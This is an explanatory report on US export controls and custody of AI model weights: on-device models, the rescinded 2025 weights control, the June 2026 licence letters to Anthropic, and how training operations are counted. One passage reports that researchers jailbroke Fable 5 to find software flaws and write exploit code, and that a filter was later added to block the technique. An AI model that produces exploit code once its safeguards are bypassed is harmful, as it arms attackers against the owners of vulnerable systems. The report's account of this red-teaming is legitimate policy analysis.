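# Export controls and custody rules for AI model weights on user devices

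## What are model weights, and what changes when a copy sits on a user's device?

Export controls are laws that require permission before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave a country. In January 2025 the United States extended its controls to the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; together with the model's architecture and code, they are enough to run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), did not enforce the new control and formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026.

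Model weights are now part of ordinary consumer products. A phone, laptop, car or robot that runs a model without a data centre has to hold all of that model's weights. Engineers call such equipment an edge device, and the weights on it are an on-device copy. A developer that keeps a model in its own data centre can decide who uses it, watch how they use it and switch it off. Once a copy is on a user's device, much of that control passes to the device's owner, and the usual export licensing procedure becomes hard to apply.

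### Weights, architecture and inference

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of arithmetic operations on a user's input. Its architecture, which engineers write as computer code, specifies the operations and their order. The code leaves open the values of the parameters, which determine how strongly one intermediate result counts towards the next. Before training, these values are arbitrary and the model's output is meaningless. During training, the developer runs large quantities of data through the model while an algorithm scores the output and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the score. After many rounds, the developer saves the final values, which are called the weights. A "3-billion-parameter model" has 3 billion of them.

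Inference means running the finished model. A language model, for example, splits the user's text into short pieces, converts them into numbers, and passes the numbers through many layers of multiplication by the weights to produce a probability for each piece of text that might come next. It adds one of the likely pieces to the text and repeats the process. Inference doesn't change the weights, but the processor has to read them repeatedly, so a device that works offline must hold them in a form its own processor can use. The maker can encrypt the stored file, but then the device also needs the key.

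The weights are also the part of a model that is expensive to reproduce. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the short-lived US control, notes that basic architectures and supporting code are often public, and that reverse engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. Training the leading models takes large clusters of advanced chips, and developers increase the scale by several multiples each year, but copying the finished weights takes only a disk. BIS therefore controlled both the chips, to limit who could train such models, and the weights, to limit who could skip the training by obtaining the finished file.

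A developer can give a small model some of a larger model's abilities through distillation, which means training the small model on the larger one's outputs. The small model does not contain the larger one's weights. According to *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Apple distilled its current models from Google's Gemini models. Much of a phone-sized model's ability can therefore come from a training effort far larger than its own.

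### How much space weights take

The size of a weights file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 3 billion weights takes up 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common precision for newly released models, and 1.5 GB at 4 bits. A model with 1 trillion weights takes up 500 GB at 4 bits. Storing each weight in fewer bits is called quantisation. It rounds the weights, because 4 bits can represent only 16 distinct values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits. Rounding reduces quality somewhat, but developers can limit the loss by simulating the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. Google offers versions of its freely downloadable Gemma 4 models trained this way and reports that they perform almost as well as the full-precision versions.

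Real file sizes are close to what the formula gives. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists a 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family that takes about 61 GB at 16 bits and 31 GB at 8 bits, where the formula gives 60 and 30. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters in a mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers, takes about 160 GB.

Limited storage therefore seldom stops someone from copying a model. Even the 500 GB file fits on an ordinary external drive. Running a model is harder, because the processor normally needs the weights in working memory, which is much scarcer than disk space. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, flagship phones can run models of up to roughly 4 billion parameters at 4 bits, or about 2 GB. Apple has since worked around that limit. Its largest on-device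 model keeps all 20 billion parameters in flash storage and loads only some of them into memory for each request, so between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time.

### What ships on devices in 2026

Google distributes a small closed model, Gemini Nano, with both Android and the Chrome browser. Google (2026) says it is available on over 140 million Android devices. The newest version, Gemini Nano 4, started on far fewer. In late August, Google listed seven phones that support it, according to Android Authority's *Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (2026).

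On a computer, Chrome tests the graphics processor, then downloads a larger or smaller version of its built-in model. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) gives examples with 4 billion and 2 billion parameters. The installed models take up about 4 GB, a figure Google confirmed to Android Authority (*Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants*, 2026). 9to5Google (2026) traced the 4 GB to a file named weights.bin in a folder on the user's disk.

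Apple currently has two on-device models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 20 billion, and the larger runs only on its most capable hardware. Apple says its AI features take up to 14 GB of storage on newer devices with more memory, up to 8 GB on other supported phones, tablets and computers, and 1.5 GB on a watch. At 16 bits per weight, the larger model alone would need 40 GB. If it fits within the 14 GB, Apple must store its weights at fewer than 6 bits each on average. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model for storage at 2 bits per weight, or about 0.75 GB in total.

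The Windows equivalent is Phi Silica, which has 3.3 billion parameters according to VentureBeat. Microsoft first built it into Copilot+ PCs, which have a dedicated AI processor (Microsoft, *Phi Silica, small but mighty on-device SLM*, 2024). Microsoft has since extended it to standard PCs with a suitable graphics processor.

Robots carry somewhat larger models. The humanoid robots in Figure's *Helix* run two networks entirely on board, a 7-billion-parameter network for understanding scenes and instructions and an 80-million-parameter network for movement. Mercedes-Benz also plans to embed speech and language models from Liquid AI in its North American vehicles, and set a target of the second half of 2026 for the first production use.

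People can also run models that no device maker has supplied. The largest dense Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, needs about 17.5 GB of memory at 4 bits, which a well-equipped laptop has. The smallest Gemma 4 model needs about 1.1 GB in its mobile version. Closed products are often based on open models like these. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) describes Gemma 4 as the foundation of Gemini Nano 4. The robotics company Figure built the larger of its two networks on an open-weight model. Google DeepMind's closed robot model, available only to selected testers, also draws on Gemma (*Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

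### Four ways of giving access

A developer can keep the model on servers it controls and answer requests over the internet, or install it on a server at a customer's site, such as a bank's own data centre. It can also build a closed model into a device or an app, or publish the weights for anyone to download. The choice determines who has custody of the weights, meaning physical or technical control over a copy and the duties that go with it. Export law does not define custody, so this report uses it as a working term.

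| Way of giving access | Who holds the bits | Who holds the decryption keys | Who can log use | Who can withdraw the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote service | Developer or its cloud host | Developer, sometimes with the host | Developer | Developer, at once |
| Server at a customer's site | Customer | Customer, or developer if contract and hardware allow | Customer; developer only by agreement | Customer; developer only if it keeps the keys or a connection |
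| Closed model in a device or app | Device owner | The device, as the maker designed it | Maker or app developer, if the software reports back | Maker through updates, owner by deletion |
| Freely downloadable weights | Everyone who downloads them | Nobody; the files need no key | Whoever runs the model | Nobody |

A remote service gives the developer the most control, though a developer may choose not to use all of it. Apple runs its larger models on Private Cloud Compute, which it designed never to store user data, so it holds the weights but keeps no record of what people ask. It can still set daily limits on features that depend on those servers. A remote service may also keep the weights in another company's buildings or in more than one country. Apple's most capable server model runs on processors in Google's cloud, and BIS accepted in 2025 that US developers may need to store models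 abroad to serve foreign customers well.

The maker of a closed model keeps some power to withdraw a copy installed on a user's device. Chrome deletes Gemini Nano when free disk space runs low, when an employer's policy disables the feature, or when the user has not met other eligibility criteria for 30 days. Users can also delete the file, but Chrome may download it again unless they turn off on-device AI in the settings. Owners of standard PCs can remove Phi Silica, while on Copilot+ PCs the system manages it. Updates and deletions affect only the installed copy, not weights that somebody has already recovered from the device (extraction) and stored elsewhere.

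Logging is even weaker on a user's device. Microsoft states that Phi Silica sends no prompts or outputs to the company or anyone else during inference. This improves privacy, which is one of the main reasons for running models locally, but it also means Microsoft cannot see misuse as it happens. Microsoft advises app developers to monitor for abuse and to include a switch that quickly disables the model if a safety problem appears.

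### Why export licensing fits mass distribution badly

A control list is a government's list of items whose export it restricts, usually with technical thresholds. A controlled item is anything that meets a description on the list. For a time, the US list had an entry for advanced model weights, ECCN 4E091. The exporter is the person or company that sends the item abroad. The end user is whoever finally receives and uses it, and the end use is what they use it for. A licence is the government's permission for a particular export, often with conditions.

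These terms suit a transaction between identifiable parties. An exporter applies to send a particular item to a particular company for a stated purpose, and officials check the company and the purpose. Under the 2025 rule, BIS planned to weigh the destination's sensitivity, the model's performance and the security requirements the recipient had agreed to. Its main worry was diversion, in which an item goes to an acceptable buyer and ends up with someone else. It cited reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips.

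A maker of phones or browsers could not meaningfully complete such an application. It has millions of end users and does not know most of them. Some never asked for the model, since Chrome starts the download when an app first calls one of the browser's AI functions. The same file can summarise an email or draft computer code, and a maker that receives no prompts cannot know how each user will use it. Phone buyers have also not agreed to keep the model secure.

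Borders cause a separate difficulty, because owners carry the copy across them. Apple assures customers that its AI features will continue to work when they travel. In mainland China, however, the features do not work on devices bought there, or on devices bought elsewhere if the owner's Apple account is registered there. Neither restriction applies to a visitor with a foreign phone and a foreign account. Microsoft, similarly, does not offer Phi Silica features in China. Makers can evidently restrict features by place of purchase, location and account. A future rule might use that ability, but blocking a feature does not control where the weights file is.

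Exports of weights would be harder to count than exports of chips. A chip leaves the country once, but a single user may receive several complete sets of weights over the life of a laptop. Chrome downloads the whole model again at every update, because the weights can change so much between versions that sending only the differences would be slow. Whether each delivery is legally an export depends on who sends what to whom, and where. Diversion is also harder to detect with weights than with hardware. An inspector can check whether a chip is where it should be, but someone who copies a weights file leaves the original in place.

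## Which model weights need a US export licence today?

As of December 2026, no entry on the US control list covers AI model weights as such. A developer can generally send the weights of a closed model, however large, to a customer in most countries without a licence. Weights that a developer has published for anyone to download are usually outside the Export Administration Regulations. Whether other weights need a licence depends on the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security can also write to a company and require a licence for a particular model. Models built for weapons come under separate, much stricter arms regulations.

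The regulations have reflected this position only recently, because ECCN 4E091 stayed in them for eighteen months after BIS decided in May 2025 not to enforce it. During that period, the Commerce Department also required a licence for two Anthropic models through an unpublished letter that did not rely on the control list.

### The 2025 rule and the decision not to enforce it

On 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which created ECCN 4E091 and required a licence to send the most advanced models' weights to any country. Licence applications for destinations outside a short list faced a presumption of denial, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The rule also included a foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to foreign items made with US technology, so weights that a foreign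 company trained on controlled US chips became subject to the EAR too. BIS did not believe any existing model met the threshold, but expected the most advanced ones to reach it soon.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before then, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reported that Jeffery Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. Older controls on advanced chips stayed in force.

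However, a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine what BIS had done. She asked about the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before the rule takes effect. GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

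GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy in the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. The policy was final, applied to every company that the 2025 rule covered, and governed future conduct. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how officials would use their discretion, and it relied on a test that courts use to decide when an agency's action is final. GAO answered that this test concerns lawsuits against agencies, not oversight by Congress. GAO found nothing final for Congress to review in the planned rescission, which only started a rulemaking process.

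The finding confirmed that ECCN 4E091 was still law, but it did not lead BIS to enforce the control. From 15 May 2025 to 19 November 2026, anyone exporting weights above the threshold legally needed a licence. Their only protection was a policy that, in GAO's view, needed to go to Congress first. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make risk-based decisions about compliance.

For much of this time it was also unclear whether the weights control would survive. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House budget office a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). In its published agenda for that rulemaking, the government referred to rescinding "portions" of the 2025 rule but did not specify which ones. The rule that removed the weights control appeared nearly nine months later,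 under a different title.

### The June 2026 letters to Anthropic

By June 2026 the most advanced model from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, existed in two versions. Mythos 5, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a limited group of partners. Fable 5 had additional safeguards and was open to the public. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They used it to identify vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit them, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

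On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. An is-informed letter is a notice to one company that it needs a licence for specified exports. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model, sending it from one foreign country to another, or transferring it within a foreign country. The requirement extended to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

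Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence uses or users in countries of concern.

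Lutnick named that second risk in the letter, referring to military-intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries, according to the Reuters report *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, published in Dawn (2026).

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It also said that it had reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and seen only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

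Lawyers and legislators also questioned the legal basis. The military-intelligence provision is tied to particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The firm also noted that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute prescribes for emerging technologies, and whether openly available models had the same capability and remained unrestricted.

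One customer, the US company Legion, sued on 23 June. Legion makes software for litigators and employs developers in Canada. It told the court that losing Fable 5 had caused "immediate, irreparable and existential" harm, Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported. It asked the court to set the directive aside, arguing in part that the government had exceeded its powers under the statute.

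Commerce relaxed the restrictions before the court could decide. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees, or its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which still referred to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The annex covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

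On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. His letter recorded the company's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and no procedure for notice or appeal.

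Legion then dropped its claims, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 7 July 2026), so the suit ended without a ruling on whether the letter was lawful. None of the letters appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A company that checked only the published regulations would not have learned of the requirement.

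A company that ships a closed model in phones or cars could need a licence even if no control-list entry covers the model. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a named model at a few hours' notice, however much computing was used to train it. In one respect, the government might have a stronger case against such a company than against one that only offers remote access. Lawyers doubted in June that remote access to a model counts as an export at all, whereas a file sent to a phone abroad does leave the country. Commerce would still need a legal ground, and a serious military-intelligence risk would be hard to show for a small model that summarises messages, especially if anyone can download a similar one.

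The shutdown is a poor guide to what would happen with models stored on devices. Anthropic served Mythos and Fable remotely, so it could cut off every user without touching their equipment. A phone maker that received the same letter could stop new downloads and try to remove installed copies through an update, but the update would miss extracted copies and phones that stayed offline.

### What the November 2026 rule removed and added

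BIS announced the rule that ended the 2025 framework on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the agency collects comments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the rule removed both ECCN 4E091 and the foreign direct product rule for weights. BIS kept the separate foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and its worldwide scope, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Many foreign-made chips therefore remain under US jurisdiction, but weights trained abroad are no longer subject to the EAR merely because a company trained them on such chips.

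BIS did not replace the old control on weights with a new one. The changes in the preamble to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) concern chips, the equipment containing them, and data centres. The summaries by Holland & Knight and Morrison Foerster also record the removal of ECCN 4E091 and list no replacement.

BIS added a control on renting out computing power. Companies with headquarters in China already needed a licence to obtain advanced US chips, but they could use the same chips through a data centre in another country. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives such companies computing power above a set limit. The same applies to companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of chip capability, added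 up across all the chips those companies can use. A data centre operator can also need a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. BIS now also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for recipients that have US headquarters or a US parent.

According to Holland & Knight, the rule requires a chip exporter to consider whether a data centre's customer, even one from an unrestricted country, is training models for a Chinese company or supplying models to one. If so, the chips may need a licence, but the rule does not require one for the weights.

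The 2025 rule covered both chips and weights, but US controls are now stricter on computing power than on weights. Giving a Chinese company access to large amounts of US computing power can require a licence, but delivering a finished closed model to the same company generally does not, unless a rule on users or uses applies.

The new control may face a legal challenge. Congress has not passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill BIS had supported that would have given it express power over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that industry raise the computing threshold and the method of adding up capacity across sites.

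### Controls that still reach weights

Model weights can still be subject to the EAR even though ECCN 4E091 has been removed. The regulations cover items of US origin, items exported from the United States, and some foreign items with US content or made with US technology. An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no control-list entry is classed as EAR99. Most unpublished weights of US origin now appear to be in this class. A model designed for equipment on the list may instead fall under the entry for that equipment's software or technology.

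EAR99 items need no licence for an ordinary sale to an ordinary customer in most countries. The remaining restrictions depend on the circumstances:

| Control | When a licence is necessary | Weights within its reach |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoes | The destination is under a comprehensive embargo, such as Cuba, Iran or North Korea | Almost all weights subject to US jurisdiction, with some exceptions |
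| Entity List | A foreign company or organisation on the list takes part in the transaction | Usually all weights subject to the EAR |
| Weapons end uses | The exporter knows that the weights will help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or with certain missiles and drones | All weights subject to the EAR |
| Military end uses | The exporter knows of a military use or user in certain countries | For Russia and Belarus, all weights subject to the EAR; for China, only listed types of item |
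| Military-intelligence end uses | The exporter knows of a military-intelligence use or user in countries that include China and Russia | All weights subject to the EAR |
| Arms regulations (ITAR) | The weights are directly related to a military item on the US Munitions List | All such weights, for nearly every foreign destination |

The Entity List names foreign parties for which BIS requires export licences. The requirement can cover every item subject to the EAR, as it did for one Chinese entity that BIS later removed from the list, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In September 2025 BIS extended the list to companies at least half owned by listed parties. It then suspended this rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China, according to International Trade Insights (2025). Unless BIS has prolonged the suspension, an exporter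 must again check who owns its customer.

Several of the other rules depend on what the exporter knows. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by ignoring warning signs. For example, BIS said in its May 2025 guidance on chips and computing services that training a model for a company based in China or another arms-embargoed country is a red flag for a possible weapons or military-intelligence use. BIS also said that a foreign company that trains a model capable of supporting such a use risks being put on the Entity List.

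### A phone model and a drone model

Suppose a US company sells a phone containing a 3-billion-parameter model for summarising text. The company has not published the weights, so they are subject to the EAR, most likely as EAR99. It needs no licence for the weights when it sells the phone to a member of the public in Germany or Japan, or generally in China. The phone has its own classification because it contains encryption, and that classification can add conditions.

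The company would need a licence to sell the phones to Iran or Cuba, although exceptions for consumer communications equipment have relaxed some embargoes. It would also need one to supply a batch of phones to a business on the Entity List, even if the staff only wanted them for email. If it learned that a Chinese military-intelligence agency was ordering the phones to use the model, the military-intelligence rule would apply. A maker can check a corporate customer against these rules before shipping, but it can seldom check shop customers. However, the rules that depend on its knowledge do not require it to know what it had no reason to suspect.

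Now suppose a defence company trains a much smaller vision model to recognise vehicles and guide an armed drone towards them. Armed drones are on the US Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which govern that list, also control software directly related to those items and the technical information required to develop or operate them. The ITAR do not mention model weights, but weights trained specifically to guide such a drone fit these descriptions closely, so the company would be wise to treat them as controlled.

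The defence company would then need State Department approval to send the weights to almost any foreign country, including most allies, unless an exemption applied. Exemptions exist for some trade with Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom. Showing the weights to a foreign engineer in the United States could also require approval. The number of parameters and the amount of computing used in training are irrelevant under the ITAR, so these rules would apply even if the drone model had a hundredth of the phone model's parameters.

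A general-purpose model does not become a military item just because a soldier uses it. If the defence company trains a published model further on images of targets, the new weights do not inherit the original's published status and need their own assessment. Helping a foreign customer build even an unmodified model into a military drone can count as a defence service, which also requires approval. The EAR's weapons rules can still apply to civilian drones outside the ITAR. For instance, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that an item will go into a drone with a range of at least 300 kilometres in one of a specified group of countries. The phone company could send its text model to a shop in one of those countries without a licence, but would need one if it knew that the buyer meant to install the model in such a drone.

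## Would a phone-sized model have met the 2025 definition of controlled weights?

A typical phone-sized model would not have met the definition based on its own training alone. ECCN 4E091 covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps, such as an addition or a multiplication), and a typical phone model takes a few hundred times fewer. However, if a small model had learned largely from the outputs of a big closed model, the operations used to train the big model could have counted toward the small one's total. Apple, for example, trains its on-device models on a larger model's outputs.

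BIS removed the entry in November 2026, so it no longer has any force, but it is still the only detailed account a US agency has given of which weights it would control and how a company should count.

### What the entry covered

The single line of operative text controlled the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10^26 or more "operations", and technical notes defined both terms. The Bureau of Industry and Security defined parameters as any values that a model learns during training, including biases (constants added to the model's intermediate results) as well as weights in the narrow sense. The architecture, code and training data are not parameters. The definition applied regardless of how many parameters a model has, how precisely a file stores them or what the model can do.

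The operations counted are the mathematical steps of pre-training, which is the first long run on general data, and of all later training. The count includes fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model for a particular task or style, but excludes collecting and preparing the data. The total does not depend on which chips the developer uses or how it writes its code.

BIS set the threshold at 10^26 training operations because models below it were already on computers around the world and foreign developers offered such models too, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous activities considerably easier. The threshold was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*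 (2025).

Some models above the threshold were exempt. The entry excluded all published weights, roughly those that anyone may obtain and pass on. It also excluded closed models that had used less training than a developer would need to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody has a motive to steal a closed model if a better one is free to download.

To apply this second exclusion, an exporter would first identify the most capable published model by its aggregate performance on widely used benchmarks. It would then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The working threshold was the higher of that estimate and 10^26 operations. BIS specified that the estimate should not fall as algorithms improve. Otherwise, the publication of a more efficient training method could have restored controls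 on models that companies were already exporting freely.

An exporter could classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy if these had appeared. It could also ask BIS for a ruling. The preamble to the rule describes the exclusion more simply, as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the legally binding entry compares the number of operations used in training. A company that used 10^26 operations to train a mediocre model could therefore have needed a licence for it even if a better one was free online.

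The threshold had probably not risen by the spring of 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, as the openly published model trained with the most computing. If Meta used 15 trillion tokens (the short pieces into which a model splits text), training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations. Newer open models are more capable, but their developers used less computing, so matching them should also take fewer than 10^26 operations unless those developers kept important methods secret. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), Gibson Dunn expected BIS to raise the 10^26 figure itself over time by amending the rule.

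### Closed models built on open ones

Many companies train a published model further and keep the result closed. The entry left such a model uncontrolled unless the additional training exceeded a limit. Published descriptions of that limit differ, even within the rule itself.

| Text | Fixed limit on additional operations | Relative limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control-list entry | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% of the operations needed to match the best published model |
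| Preamble to the rule | 2 × 10^25 | The same 25% |
| Perkins Coie | 2.5 × 10^25 | 25% of the "total training" operations |
| Mondaq | 10^25 | 10% of the training operations |

In every version, the higher of the two limits applies. Only the entry's figures have legal force, and they are consistent with each other, since 2.5 × 10^25 is exactly a quarter of 10^26. Perkins Coie gives the right numbers but doesn't say what the 25% is a percentage of, and it is not a percentage of the model's own training. Mondaq's figures match neither part of the official document.

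A model over the limit was controlled only if its total also reached 10^26 operations. The exclusion therefore made a difference only if the published model had used at least 7.5 × 10^25 operations. A company that started from a model trained with less could not reach 10^26 without exceeding the limit. Llama 3.1 had used about half that threshold, so the discrepancies between these texts probably affected no ordinary fine-tuned model while the entry was in the regulations.

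### The arithmetic for a phone model

BIS included a worked example of how to count. It takes the simplest kind of network layer, in which every input connects to every output, with N parameters in total. To process one item of training data, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which makes 2N operations. It then works backwards through the layer to find out how each parameter should change, which takes another 4N. For D items of data, the total is:

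training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

For a language model, D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training a phone model with 3 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^23 operations. The threshold is about 370 times higher. The next table applies the same 15 trillion tokens to other sizes. The token count is assumed for comparison and does not come from the developers.

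| Model size | Example | Training operations | Distance below 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Apple's smaller on-device model | 2.7 × 10^23 | 370 times |
| 7 billion | Larger network in Figure's robots | 6.3 × 10^23 | 160 times |
| 31 billion | Largest dense Gemma 4 model | 2.8 × 10^24 | 36 times |
| 405 billion | Llama 3.1 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.7 times |
| 1.1 trillion | No particular model | 10^26 | At the threshold |

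A developer would have to train the 3-billion-parameter model on about 5,600 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations, so more data would not bring a phone-sized model up to the threshold.

Some models, including Apple's larger on-device model, use only part of their parameters at a time. BIS's example doesn't cover this design, but the technical notes concern operations needed for training, so the natural reading is to count only the parameters in use for each token. If Apple trained its 20-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens with at most 4 billion parameters active, the total would be at most 3.6 × 10^23 operations. Counting all 20 billion parameters would give 1.8 × 10^24. Both figures are far below the threshold.

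### Quantised and pruned copies of a covered model

Quantisation rounds the weights but does not undo any training, so a quantised copy of a covered model still comes from a run of at least 10^26 operations. The provision on foreign-made weights makes it hard to argue that rounded weights fall outside the definition because they are no longer the values the model learned.

That provision is the foreign direct product rule for weights, which treated a computing cluster abroad as a plant and the weights as its product. Weights that met the definition were therefore subject to the EAR if they were produced using controlled chips. BIS said this included weights modified after training, for example by fine-tuning or quantisation. So a foreign company could not remove a covered model from the EAR by quantising it on chips outside US jurisdiction. Gibson Dunn expected few closed models above the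 threshold to fall outside the rule, because most advanced chips depend on US technology. It doubted, however, that every foreign developer would hear of the US claim of jurisdiction or accept it.

No equivalent sentence exists for weights made in the United States, but it would be odd if BIS had controlled a quantised model made abroad and not the same file made in California. Quantisation alone could hardly have shrunk a covered model enough to fit on a phone. At 2 bits per weight, 1.1 trillion parameters take up about 275 GB, roughly 20 times the maximum storage Apple's AI features use on a device.

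Pruning removes weights that contribute little to the output, usually followed by some retraining to recover lost performance. BIS did not name pruning, but the provision on foreign weights ends its examples with "other techniques", which would seem to include it. The remaining weights are values learned in the original run. Even if the pruned model counts as a new model, its training consists of the original pre-training plus the retraining, and the entry counted both.

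The text does not say when a model cut down from a controlled one stops counting the original's training operations. A developer who reduced a model from 1.1 trillion parameters to 3 billion would delete 99.7% of them, and the result might perform no better than an ordinary phone model. Under the entry's wording, it would still count as having used 10^26 operations in training. The exclusion for models that match free ones would not help, because it also depends on operations. A company in this position could have relied on the preamble's looser language about "less powerful" models, or asked BIS for a classification.

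### Small models distilled from a covered one

A distilled model (the student) contains none of the weights of the larger model whose outputs it learned from (the teacher), so one might expect the teacher's training to be irrelevant. BIS anticipated the point in a technical note on data that a model generates. The count works as follows:

1. If more than 10% of the student's training operations involve unpublished data from a single model, the operations that model used to generate the data count towards the student.
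2. If the generating model's weights are also unpublished, the operations used to train it count as well.
3. Different versions of one model, such as fine-tuned variants, count as a single model, and no training operation counts twice.

The teacher's operations therefore counted if there was enough unpublished data and the teacher was closed. For example, the 3-billion-parameter student might have got a tenth of its 15 trillion training tokens, or slightly more, from a closed teacher with 1.1 trillion parameters. The student's own training takes 2.7 × 10^23 operations. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating 1.5 trillion tokens adds 3.3 × 10^24 operations, twelve times as many. The teacher's training adds another 10^26. The total is over the threshold, so the student's weights would have needed a licence, like the teacher's.

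The addition could even have made a student model controlled when its teacher was not. A closed teacher trained with 9.7 × 10^25 operations is below the threshold, but adding the operations for the same data generation and the student's own training puts the student's total just above it.

A developer had several ways to stay below the threshold. It could keep the teacher's share under 10%, which allowed the common practice of pre-training a small model on ordinary text and using a large model's answers only for a short final stage. It could use a teacher with published weights, so that only the data generation counted. It could also avoid the addition by publishing the generated data. Finally, it could publish the student, since the entry did not control published weights, whatever they had learned from.

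Several matters remain unsettled:

- In one form of distillation the teacher writes no new text. It supplies its probabilities for each next token in text that people wrote, and the student learns to reproduce them. BIS did not say whether those probabilities are data that the teacher "generated". The purpose of the note suggests that they are.
- A developer may use several closed teachers, each for 5% of the training. The first step refers to a single model with more than 10%, but a later sentence deals with multiple models and counts only the one with the most training. It isn't clear whether their shares add up.
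- A closed student may start from an open model. If the teacher's training counts as "additional" training, the student exceeds the limit for models built on open ones. The definition of operations applies to the whole entry, so this is the more literal reading, but BIS did not address the case.

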